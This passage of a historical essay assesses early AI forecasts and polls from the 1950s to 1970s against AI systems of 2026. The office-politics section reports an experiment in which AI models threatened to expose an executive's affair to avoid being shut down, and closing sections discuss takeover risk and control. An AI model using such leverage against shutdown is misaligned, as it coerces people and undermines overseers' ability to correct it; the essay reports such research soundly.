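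Still, McCarthy was an optimist. At the 1961 panel discussion where Minsky talked about the IBM computer, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. In 2006, according to Nilsson, McCarthy recalled that the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name, had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Neither remark confirms the ten-year forecast.

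### Why they expected it so soon

Chess mattered so much to these researchers because many of them thought it was representative of intellect in general. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behavior. People need intelligence to play chess well, but a machine can find good moves in other ways, for instance by examining far more positions than any person could. That skill doesn't help with drafting a sick-leave policy, which was Simon's own example of a problem without a clear method. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also pointed out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and this evidence was already available in 1957.

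Good's more modest reason for writing chess programs was that they shed light on AI "without being too difficult to write". He also saw that a program could beat a grandmaster with an opening trap from its memory, which he called "a hollow victory". To prevent this, he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions. Testers use the same idea when they give a program problems it can't have memorized.

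The early programs also seemed to contain methods that would work on any problem. The Logic Theorist and its successor, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, worked backwards and broke the problem into smaller ones. According to McCorduck's memoir, the programs succeeded well enough to confirm an old belief that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence". The methods were general, and Shakey's planner used them too, but it was a mistake to think that they were enough.

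The trouble is how fast the number of possibilities grows. A program with ten choices at each step faces 100,000 different sequences of five steps. A PDP-6, at 250,000 operations a second and one operation per sequence, would get through them in less than half a second. With 15 steps it would need about 127 years. Rules of thumb reduce the number, but good ones usually depend on knowledge that somebody had to supply for each new subject. In the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Simon wrote that after the first burst of programs Newell worked increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. In 1982 a Fortune writer called the underlying error the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that a simple system that works is a step towards a generally intelligent one.

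The third hope was that machines would do much of the work themselves. Good gave the clearest version of this argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first step follows from the definition, but an explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. If each new machine brought only half the improvement of the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first. The argument also assumes a machine that nobody knew how to build. It may explain why events would move quickly once such a machine existed, but it can't show that one would exist by 1978.

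Good based his date on a comparison with evolution, which took billions of years to produce a baby, though only about a million of those years went into the human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine and teach it how it was constructed. Good noted that a lizard can't play checkers at all. If he was right that the lizard was the hard part, the checkers and logic programs that so encouraged Simon and Minsky had not begun to address the main problem.

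Simon expected the opposite order, with reasoning first and eyes, hands and legs much later. His date, 1980, is close to Good's, 1978, but their reasons contradict each other, so the agreement adds very little support to either forecast.

Good did better at predicting the kind of machine. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" with a great many parts working at once, which would learn from reward and correction as a child does. This roughly describes today's leading AI systems, though he pictured the artificial neurons communicating by tiny radios. In a note in his 1962 essay, he passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments with artificial neural nets might be very misleading if the nets were too small.

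### Licklider, Shannon and Dreyfus

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran ARPA's computing office, thought that machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) dealt with the years before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider wrote that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". That range is for how long the partnership would last, which puts its end between 1975 and 2465. McCarthy later joked about a similar range, four to four hundred years.

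In 1957 Licklider kept track of what he did during working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer could take over much of that work without being intelligent. The partnership he proposed between people and computers was therefore useful whether the human-level machine took 20 years or 500, which made it a much safer basis for a research program than Simon's dates.

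Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted that the computers of the day were the right kind of machine. He accepted that a computer can imitate any other machine, including a brain if the brain is a machine. But someone first has to describe the other machine exactly, which nobody could do for the brain, and the imitation may be very slow. At the 1961 panel he said that one wrong connection usually makes a computer fail, while a brain keeps working with many faulty parts, and that computers mostly do one thing at a time, while a brain does many. He suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer in which no single part had an easily described job.

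In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programs in the next 10 or 20 years. He expected little that was spectacular from artificial neural networks in the same period, because the largest had a few thousand neurons and he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He described machines smarter than people as a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

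The most detailed criticism came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, in a 1965 report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus argued that work on games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had all succeeded quickly on easy cases and then slowed down. He thought they all slowed because people don't do these things by working through explicit facts and rules. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising, with the rest of the position at the back of his mind, and only then starts to count out moves. A listener understands an ambiguous sentence from the situation. A program without these abilities has to search through more and more possibilities as the task gets harder, so Dreyfus thought that making it larger wouldn't bring it much closer to human intelligence.

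Dreyfus also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was true at the time, as RealClearBooks notes, but in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, the program that Darrach later praised in Life. The loss showed that chess programs were improving faster than his account of a slowdown suggested. It did not refute his argument about how people think, because a program can beat an amateur by search alone.

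Papert replied to Dreyfus at length in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, but according to Muehlhauser, AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did answer. Muehlhauser got the impression from McCorduck's history that Dreyfus was badly informed and that researchers were right to ignore him. After reading Dreyfus's report, he decided its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He acknowledged that this was easier to see 50 years later.

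Dreyfus was partly to blame for the quarrel. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, and decades later Hart still described him as someone who thought AI was impossible in principle. The narrower claim about those methods has lasted. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, and they recognize faces and translate languages without anyone writing out the rules.

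### Where Life's dates fit

The forecasts in this table concern different events, so small differences between their horizons mean little.

| Forecast | Event | Horizon in years | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 10 | 1967 |
| Good, 1959 | "Really useful artificial brain", if within a century | 13 to 30 | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines match the brain's problem solving | 10 | 1970 |
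| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 20 | 1980 |
| Licklider, 1960 | Machines no longer need human partners | 15 to 505 | 1975 to 2465 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us" | A lifetime | About 2000, or 2016 by his own life |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines | 16 | 1978 |
| McCarthy, 1963 (secondhand, an aim) | "Fully intelligent machine" | 10 | 1973 |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Up to 35 | By 2000 |
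| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 25 to 30 | 1992 to 1997 |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 14 to 34 | 1984 to 2004 |
| Minsky in Life, 1970 (disputed) | Average human intelligence | 3 to 8 | 1973 to 1978 |
| Unnamed researchers in Life, 1970 | The same | 15 | 1985 |

No signed forecast of anything like a human-level machine gives as short a time as the Minsky quotation. The only other forecast from 1970 is Good's, and his range starts six years after the last date in the quotation. Darrach's unnamed researchers said "15 years", which is optimistic but much less unusual, since 1985 falls just inside Good's range and is later than Simon's date of 1980.

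The dates in the quotation look less strange than how few years away they were. In 1962 Good had named 1978, and McCarthy's reported aim implied 1973. Anyone in 1970 who still believed the forecasts of the early 1960s would have expected the machine within about ten years. Minsky's own 1967 forecast, though, extended to the 1990s.

Simon, Good and Minsky made all of the signed forecasts of intelligent machines. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon such machines might arrive, and he suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about the timing.

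## What polls and collections of forecasts show

A poll avoids part of this problem because it also includes researchers who would never have published a forecast. The poll closest in date to the Life article, from 1972, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in AI or close to it. Most expected a human-level machine much later than Simon did, and later than anyone Darrach quoted.

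### The 1972 poll

Donald Michie of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence published the results in the journal Nature. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, showed them as curves on a small graph. Participants estimated how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". They also estimated when AI would produce significant industrial spin-offs, when it would contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain studies would contribute to AI. Muehlhauser took the percentages for the first question from a more readable table that another group printed in 1973:

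| Answer | Share | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

Michie explained very little about the method, and AI Impacts' summary page, *Michie Survey*, couldn't establish whether he ran the poll himself. He didn't say how the 67 people were chosen, how many others declined, or what counted as "adult human level". It's also unclear whether people who thought such a machine impossible could give any answer except "more than 50 years". The number of participants is uncertain too, because *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) gives 63. Neither number quite fits the table, since no whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 32 percent and none out of 63 rounds to 42 percent. A few participants probably skipped the question.

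Grace counted only five possible answers and put the median at 50 years, or 2022, but she pointed out that someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If the views of those who answered 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. Either way, the typical participant expected to wait roughly twice as long as Simon had expected in 1960.

Michie put little weight on the numbers. He wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so a poll could only record "subjective opinion". He listed seven abilities that a basic intelligent system would need, including making plans, recovering when they fail and learning from past mistakes. Each ability already existed in some experimental program, and he thought complete systems "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. He treated the time needed to bring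 them to near-human performance as a separate question, which he didn't answer.

He also explained why robots were harder to build than they looked. The Apollo spacecraft's computer could navigate to the moon and back because a few equations described everything it had to handle. A trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a robot, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. He reported that planners thought ten years of AI research had to come before a vehicle could explore Mars by itself. Darrach had named only "the right devices" as a requirement for sending Shakey to the moon.

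The poll also covered the danger that fills the second half of the Life article, an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". So Minsky's reported worry about losing control was common among researchers, including many who must have thought the machines were decades away. Most participants still expected AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

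### Could Darrach have heard "give us 15 years"?

Darrach's unnamed researchers thought a human-level machine would take until 1985, 13 years after the poll. At most 27 percent of the participants could have agreed with them, and some of those must have been thinking of dates closer to 1992. The Minsky quotation, which gave 1978 at the latest, had even less support. AI Impacts wrote that almost all participants expected no human-level system "for over twenty years", which can't be right if more than a quarter chose 20 years or less. It probably meant that hardly anyone chose less than 20 years.

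Darrach could still have reported his conversations honestly. Hearing a view from three researchers out of six would be enough for a reporter to call it "a common remark". If he asked six researchers picked at random from a group like Michie's, where 27 percent expected the machine within 20 years, the chance that at least three held that view is about one in five.

Darrach also drew his sources from a few famous American laboratories, whose researchers may have been more optimistic than the field as a whole. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a freshman in 1974, and that he wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems "were looking more difficult". This is one man's recollection, which Muehlhauser takes from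 McCorduck's history, but it describes the laboratory where Minsky worked, only four years after Life's interview.

Darrach also claimed that everyone he asked agreed such a machine would come. The poll can't confirm or refute this, because the 42 percent who chose "more than 50 years" could include both people who expected the machine eventually and people who thought it would never come.

### What experts expected from particular products

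Stephen Coles, who ran the ramp experiment with Shakey, also helped carry out a much more detailed survey of AI experts. His partners were Jay Tenenbaum, another SRI researcher, and Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the aerospace company Lockheed. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) started from the position that machines were "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought, so they asked about products instead. They asked for separate dates for the first prototype and for commercial sale.

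A longer account for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974) explains the procedure. The four researchers drew up a list of 21 imaginary products and took it to a workshop of engineers in San Francisco. The participants played consultants to International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., a company that had hired excellent staff and now had to decide what to sell.

Forty-one AI experts took part in a Delphi study, in which organizers collect anonymous answers, show each expert the group's overall view, and let everyone revise. The study had three rounds and took each expert about five hours.

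The magazine illustrated nine of the products. These are the expected dates for eight of them, along with what machines could already do:

| Product | What existed by 1974 | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by face, voice or fingerprint | Systems that struggled beyond 50 to 100 people | Late 1970s |
| Order taker that answers spoken questions | Could be built for about 500 items | About 1980 |
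| Medical diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | Programs that accepted typed symptoms and test results | About 1980 |
| Factory robot that sees what it is assembling | Robots that repeated fixed movements without sight | About 1980 |
| Game player that can learn a new game from a person | A separate program for each game | By 1980 |
| Robot tutor, close to a human teacher | Programs that let students ask unexpected questions | Early 1980s |
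| System that monitors incoming data and draws its own conclusions | Programs that depended on people to select the data | Early 1980s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |

The ninth product, also forecast for the mid-1980s, was a set of computer-controlled artificial organs. The workshop thought all nine would probably be available within 15 years, along with four others, including a machine with an animal's brain and eyes built into it. The article doesn't describe the remaining eight of the original 21. If the workshop found those less feasible, the magazine's readers saw only the more hopeful part of the list.

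These dates are far more optimistic than those in Michie's poll, although both groups knew the field. This is partly because a prototype of one product is much easier to build than a human-level machine. But the experts expected a prototype tutor nearly as good as a human teacher in about ten years, and such a tutor has to understand ordinary language and work out what a confused student is thinking. In the same article, the four researchers listed representation, perception, language and reasoning as fundamental unsolved problems. For language, they gave the example of a car that runs over a toy in a driveway. In the sentence "It was nicked and had to be repaved", "it" can only mean the driveway, but a program has to know about toys, cars and paving to work that out.

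The difference between the two surveys comes partly from their questions. People who picture a specific machine seem to think about how to build it and give a date, while those who picture "adult human level" have to think about everything it includes. The Minsky quotation defines average intelligence by five specific activities, and a researcher whom Darrach asked about a machine that tells jokes and greases cars might well have given an earlier date than they would have given Michie.

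The organizers acknowledged weaknesses in their method. They knew that forecasters tend to overestimate the near future and underestimate the distant one. Some of the experts disliked the questionnaire but didn't think it worth correcting, and answered half-heartedly. The study also asked people to rate their own expertise, and most called themselves moderately expert, probably because real experts rated themselves more modestly than beginners did. That made it hard to give extra weight to the best-informed answers. One critic the organizers contacted compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon. This is the same error as the first-step fallacy.

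### The collections of published forecasts

Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on human-level machines between the 1972 poll and 2005, so tracing opinion across those three decades means using forecasts that individuals happened to publish. The best-known analysis is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which used a database of 95 predictions. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts contradicted one another considerably, and as a group their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes.

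The cluster at 15 to 25 years has become a standard reason to distrust AI forecasts, since it suggests that people always predict the machine will arrive in the same comfortable number of years. But forecasters could reasonably give the same estimate decades apart. If success depends on a discovery that has the same chance of happening every year, about 3.4 percent, the median wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years after two decades without success. The probability of 50 years without success is about 18 percent. However, a forecaster who sees those 50 years pass should also start to suspect that the yearly chance was lower than 3.4 percent, and should make the next forecast longer.

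A bigger problem is where the forecasts came from. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assembled the original collection. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of it into four groups:

- five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971;
- 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s;
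- 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the future of technology, conducted in 2011 and 2012;
- 29 others.

These add up to 75, not 65. The last number is probably a misprint for 19, because Muehlhauser also wrote that the first three groups make up about 70 percent of the total, and 46 out of 65 is 71 percent.

Muehlhauser concluded that the sample was narrow. Members of a single mailing list read one another's arguments, so 18 of their forecasts contain much less information than 18 from people who had never met. The collectors also belonged to the same social world as the forecasters. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, which created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Collectors who knew more machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

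The collection has even fewer forecasts from the period around the Life article. Between 1971 and 1992, the search found only three by individuals, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power to the point where machines might match the brain. Grace found only 11 predictions from before 1980 in MIRI's data besides the 1972 poll, which had more than 60 participants. The poll also appears twice, because the collectors entered it once under Michie's name and once under those of Firschein and Coles, who had only reprinted the results. A graph with one dot per entry gives each poll entry the same weight as one person's guess.

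### Why bold forecasts survive

The poll allows a rough estimate of how far published forecasts could mislead. In it, 27 percent of researchers expected a human-level machine within 20 years. If they were five times as likely as the others to publish a date, short forecasts would make up 65 percent of those in print (1.35 / 2.08), although nearly three-quarters of the researchers disagreed with them. The factor of five is an assumption, but it doesn't seem too high if Muehlhauser is right that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about timing.

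Journalists select again, as Darrach did when he gave Minsky's forecast far more space than his colleagues' doubts. People retell a forecast of a thinking machine by 1978 after the date has passed, but nobody retells the answer of a computer scientist who ticked "more than 50 years". The bold forecasts are therefore the easiest to find when somebody compiles a database. A list of dates also can't include people who thought the machine was impossible.

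The famous forecasts still matter. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy led laboratories, trained students and advised research funders, so their opinions had more influence than an average participant's. Their forecasts are good evidence of what some of the field's leaders believed, but not of what most of its members believed.

### Later surveys and the wording of the question

Modern surveys ask for probabilities, which Michie's poll apparently didn't do. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from 170 participants were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Half of the 1972 participants had expected the machine to exist by 2022, while the median participant in the later survey gave it a 10 percent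 chance by then.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation completely, they gave an even chance only by 2116. The second date was 69 years after the first, although it should have been no later, since an occupation is made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

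The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, so answers from 2023 are an unreliable guide to what researchers think in December 2026. The effect of the wording is likely to last longer. Two descriptions of nearly the same event produced answers 69 years apart among thousands of specialists, so much of the gap between "give us 15 years" in Life and "50 years" in Michie's poll could come from how each person understood the question.

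## How the forecasts turned out

Before 1973, AI researchers predicted at least half a dozen dates by which a human-level machine would exist, and all of those dates passed without one. Forecasts for dates closer to the present are harder to judge, because the systems of December 2026 fit some interpretations of the old forecasts but not others.

### What machines could do by 1978 and 1985

The period forecast in the Minsky quotation ran from November 1973 to November 1978. At the start of it, one of the most admired programs was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd had written at MIT. It could converse in English about toy blocks on a simulated table, keep track of which block it had moved and explain why, but it had no information about anything else. By the end of the period, the Harpy program at Carnegie Mellon University could follow spoken sentences made from about 1,000 words, and Stanford's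 MYCIN could recommend drugs for certain serious infections about as well as specialists. Robots were further behind. In 1979 Moravec's wheeled cart at Stanford took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

None of these systems could have done an average person's job. Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". This understates the progress that Harpy and MYCIN represented, but it is fair about general intelligence. Nilsson recalled in 1995 that the field had turned from general problem solvers to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because general systems were hard to build.

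The unnamed researchers who told Darrach they needed 15 years had until November 1985. By then AI was making money. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. But Fortune pointed out in 1984 that expert systems couldn't learn, so they were far from a machine that would "educate itself with fantastic speed".

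### The signed forecasts and the poll

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| The same: computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996, or later on a strict reading |
| The same: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed date |
| The same: most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | Never happened |
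| Good, 1959: "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960: machines match the brain's problem solving | 1970 | Missed by about half a century |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Still not true in 2026 |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may surpass us" | A lifetime | Too hedged to fail |
| Good, 1962: machines design better machines | 1978 | Partly true in 2026 |
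| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 1992 to 1997 | Missed, but fits 2026 quite well |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

The chess date, 1997, is the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. Simon's word "discover" is a stretch because a person had posed the problem, but AI systems now settle famous open problems, so the prediction has now been fulfilled. In 1998, when Simon described his four predictions as highly successful, two had arguably come true, each about three decades late.

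Some forecasters missed by far more than others. Suppose that the systems of 2026 count as human-level. The wait from November 1970 was then 56 years, which is 7 to 19 times as long as the forecast in the Minsky quotation and almost four times as long as Darrach's unnamed researchers predicted. Simon predicted 20 years in 1960, and the wait was 66. The forecasts by Minsky in 1967 and Good in 1970 were each too short by a factor of about two. The typical participant in the 1972 poll was much closer, expecting a wait of 42 to 50 years when the actual wait was 54.

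Whether today's systems count as human-level machines is open to argument. The best of them often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they answer written questions in almost any academic subject far better than an average adult. They also make mistakes that few adults would make. They can keep notes on earlier work, but their trained networks don't normally change as they work. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still lists as open his prediction that no AI system will have "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse before 2030. Someone who judges by finished work could reasonably say that the human-level machine has arrived for most desk jobs, but someone who wants a colleague who gets better at the job with experience could reasonably disagree.

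The 27 percent of respondents who expected a human-level machine by 1992, the poll's first cutoff, were wrong by a wide margin. The 32 percent who chose 20 to 50 years had until the end of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. It could write a passable essay on nearly any subject, but it made up facts and made mistakes in simple reasoning, so it fell short of "adult human level" on most readings. The 42 percent who chose more than 50 years are right so far, though some of them may have meant never.

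A few forecasters did better on other questions than on dates. Simon was right that machines would master reasoning long before the use of hands and legs. Good wrongly expected a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard to come first. Programs prove theorems, but no robot is as agile as a lizard. He did foresee large neural networks, however, whereas Simon had favored programs that manipulate symbols. Shannon correctly expected neural networks to produce little that was spectacular before the 1980s. The partnership between people and computers that Licklider predicted has already lasted more than four decades longer than his main estimate of 15 years.

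### The five tests

The date on which machines managed each of the five activities in the Minsky quotation depends heavily on how strictly one reads it.

| Test | Loosest reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Read Shakespeare | Reads a printed page aloud: 1976 | Discusses a play intelligently: early to mid-2020s |
| Grease a car | A pump oils the chassis: 1930s | Services any car in an ordinary garage: not yet |
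| Play office politics | Bargains and makes alliances in a game: 2022 | Holds its own in a workplace for months: partial |
| Tell a joke | Prints a stored joke: before 1970 | Makes up jokes as good as most people's: by 2024 |
| Have a fight | Simulated quarrel: before 1970 | Fights a person hand to hand, unaided: not yet |

In January 1976, with almost three years of the window left, the inventor Ray Kurzweil unveiled a machine that scanned ordinary print and read it aloud to blind people. It could have read all of *Hamlet* aloud, but it couldn't understand the play. Machines that could discuss a text took much longer. In March 2023, OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, scored only 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature that American high school students take. Progress since then has been very fast. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the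 blogger jefftk (2026) describes a morning in November 2026 that he spent going through Good's paper with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to see which ideas had held up. He left the most technical ideas to an appendix written by the model because he wasn't expert enough to judge them. A system that can help assess a dense paper from the 1960s should have little trouble discussing *Hamlet*, since its training data includes far more commentary on the play.

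The prediction that a machine would be able to grease a car is the clearest failure. In 1970 the job meant crawling underneath with a grease gun and finding a dozen or so fittings, some of them under dirt. Carmakers now seal most of the joints, so the job has largely disappeared without any robot learning to do it. Robots still can't do comparable jobs in places that nobody has prepared for them. Brooks doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030. He also knows of no robot that has been shown to repeatedly help an old person out of bed, wash them or get them to the toilet. He is defending his own published predictions, but he has experience with robots in homes, where a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots. His complaint that the "homes" used in demonstrations have none of the usual clutter is also easy to check.

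Machines have made progress with office politics. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero placed in the top tenth of players in online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language and often betray one another. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment that put AI models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. The models learned that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair, and many of them threatened to expose him. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so it is weak evidence of how often models would behave like this in a real office. But the models clearly worked out what people wanted and what would hurt them. Other parts of office politics, such as earning trust and remembering who owes whom a favor, take longer and depend on a continuing role in one workplace, which AI agents are only beginning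 to have.

The average person's jokes are a low standard to meet. In a 2024 study by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz, readers rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as funnier than those most ordinary people wrote from the same prompts.

On the loosest reading, machines had already passed the last test, having a fight, when Life printed it. Darrach reported that two copies of Loehlin's program Aldous could get acquainted, make friends and "have fights". In a different sense of fighting, homing torpedoes had been used in combat since 1943. But if Minsky meant an ordinary physical fight, no machine can yet do it without a human operator, and people usually control the humanoid robots that box in public.

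No single machine passes all five tests in 2026. The quotation also has the order backwards, since it describes a machine that first matches an average person in every area and then quickly reaches genius level. Instead, machines learned to do research-level mathematics without being able to change a tire.

### The article's smaller predictions

Brooks has had trouble scoring his own predictions because the technology that arrives often differs from what people imagined. When he wrote about flying cars in 2018, he meant cars that could also fly. The term has since come to mean electric helicopters without wheels, which can't move on the ground. Several of the predictions in Life have also come true in a different form than people imagined.

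Computers mastered chess later than forecast. Darrach thought Mac Hack would probably "master the masters" by 1974 or 1975. David Levy, a Scottish master, had bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and McCarthy, Michie and later Papert bet against him. In 1978 Levy beat the world's best program 3½ to 1½ and won the bet. Bell Laboratories' chess machine Belle reached a master's rating in 1983, and Deep Blue's victory followed in 1997. Both machines used special hardware to examine enormous numbers of positions.

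Recognizing faces with "a few equations" turned out to be more feasible than it had seemed. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland of MIT showed that a program could recognize people by treating each face as a weighted sum of a few dozen standard images, using mathematics that fits on a page. The program worked best when everyone faced the camera in similar light. In 2014, neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers became the first programs to recognize faces in ordinary photographs about as well as people do.

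The programs that write programs, which Lederberg had forecast, took about half a century to arrive. He had planned to explain the rules to them, but today's systems learned mostly from huge collections of code that people had already written. They learned from books in much the same way. Darrach had complained that no program could browse through a book and "grow as he goes", and this is still partly true, because a model is trained on most of its text before anyone uses it.

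Robots now work in warehouses. Brooks's current company has them all over North America, and he says they run without remote operators, though any worker can grab one by its handlebar and redirect it. These robots took decades of research on sensors, maps and navigation, so Darrach's phrase "very little change in program and equipment" was badly wrong. The Soviet rover Lunokhod 1 landed on the moon on 17 November 1970, three days before the date on his article, and drove around for about ten months. A crew on Earth steered it remotely, whereas the article had forecast a robot that would explore "without a single beep of direction".

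Darrach was most reliable on hardware. In the early 1970s, engineers attached a laser store to the ILLIAC IV supercomputer that could hold about a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold that much, but this storage capacity alone does not make a machine intelligent.

### Self-improvement, monitoring and control

Part of the spiral that the men at Project MAC expected, in which computers build better computers, is happening in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's coding agents affect its own AI research, contains estimates of how often the agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

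| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself considers humans "still central to AI development".

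The unfinished tasks limit how much agents can speed up research. If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 54 percent at their old pace, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast, and better performance on the first 46 percent could never raise that figure. Agents can get past this limit by doing research that people would never have had time for. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work, a figure that seems to include some of this extra research. It is hard to tell from outside the company whether the extra output is as valuable per day. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as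 they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The spiral of self-improvement that Minsky feared has begun in software, though people still do much of the work. In Life's version, computers also built their successors' hardware, but AI companies still depend on chip factories and construction crews for that.

Darrach wrote that people could check what computers were doing, but that this was already difficult with the larger ones and that future machines "may be far too complex to keep track of". He was right about the difficulty, but he couldn't have known the main reason for it, which is that nobody writes the rules inside a neural network as people wrote every instruction in a 1970 computer. Even a network's makers therefore have to study it to find out how it works. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback and heads the Alignment Research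 Center, said in an interview that the field's risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano's worries about control are close to Minsky's argument that a country with a rival close behind can't just unplug its computers. He fears that companies won't be able to slow down at a dangerous moment, because their security is weak and China could steal the most advanced system or the methods for building it. The same reasoning now applies to a different rival, and it is stronger than it was in 1970, when there was no system that anybody would have been afraid to switch off.

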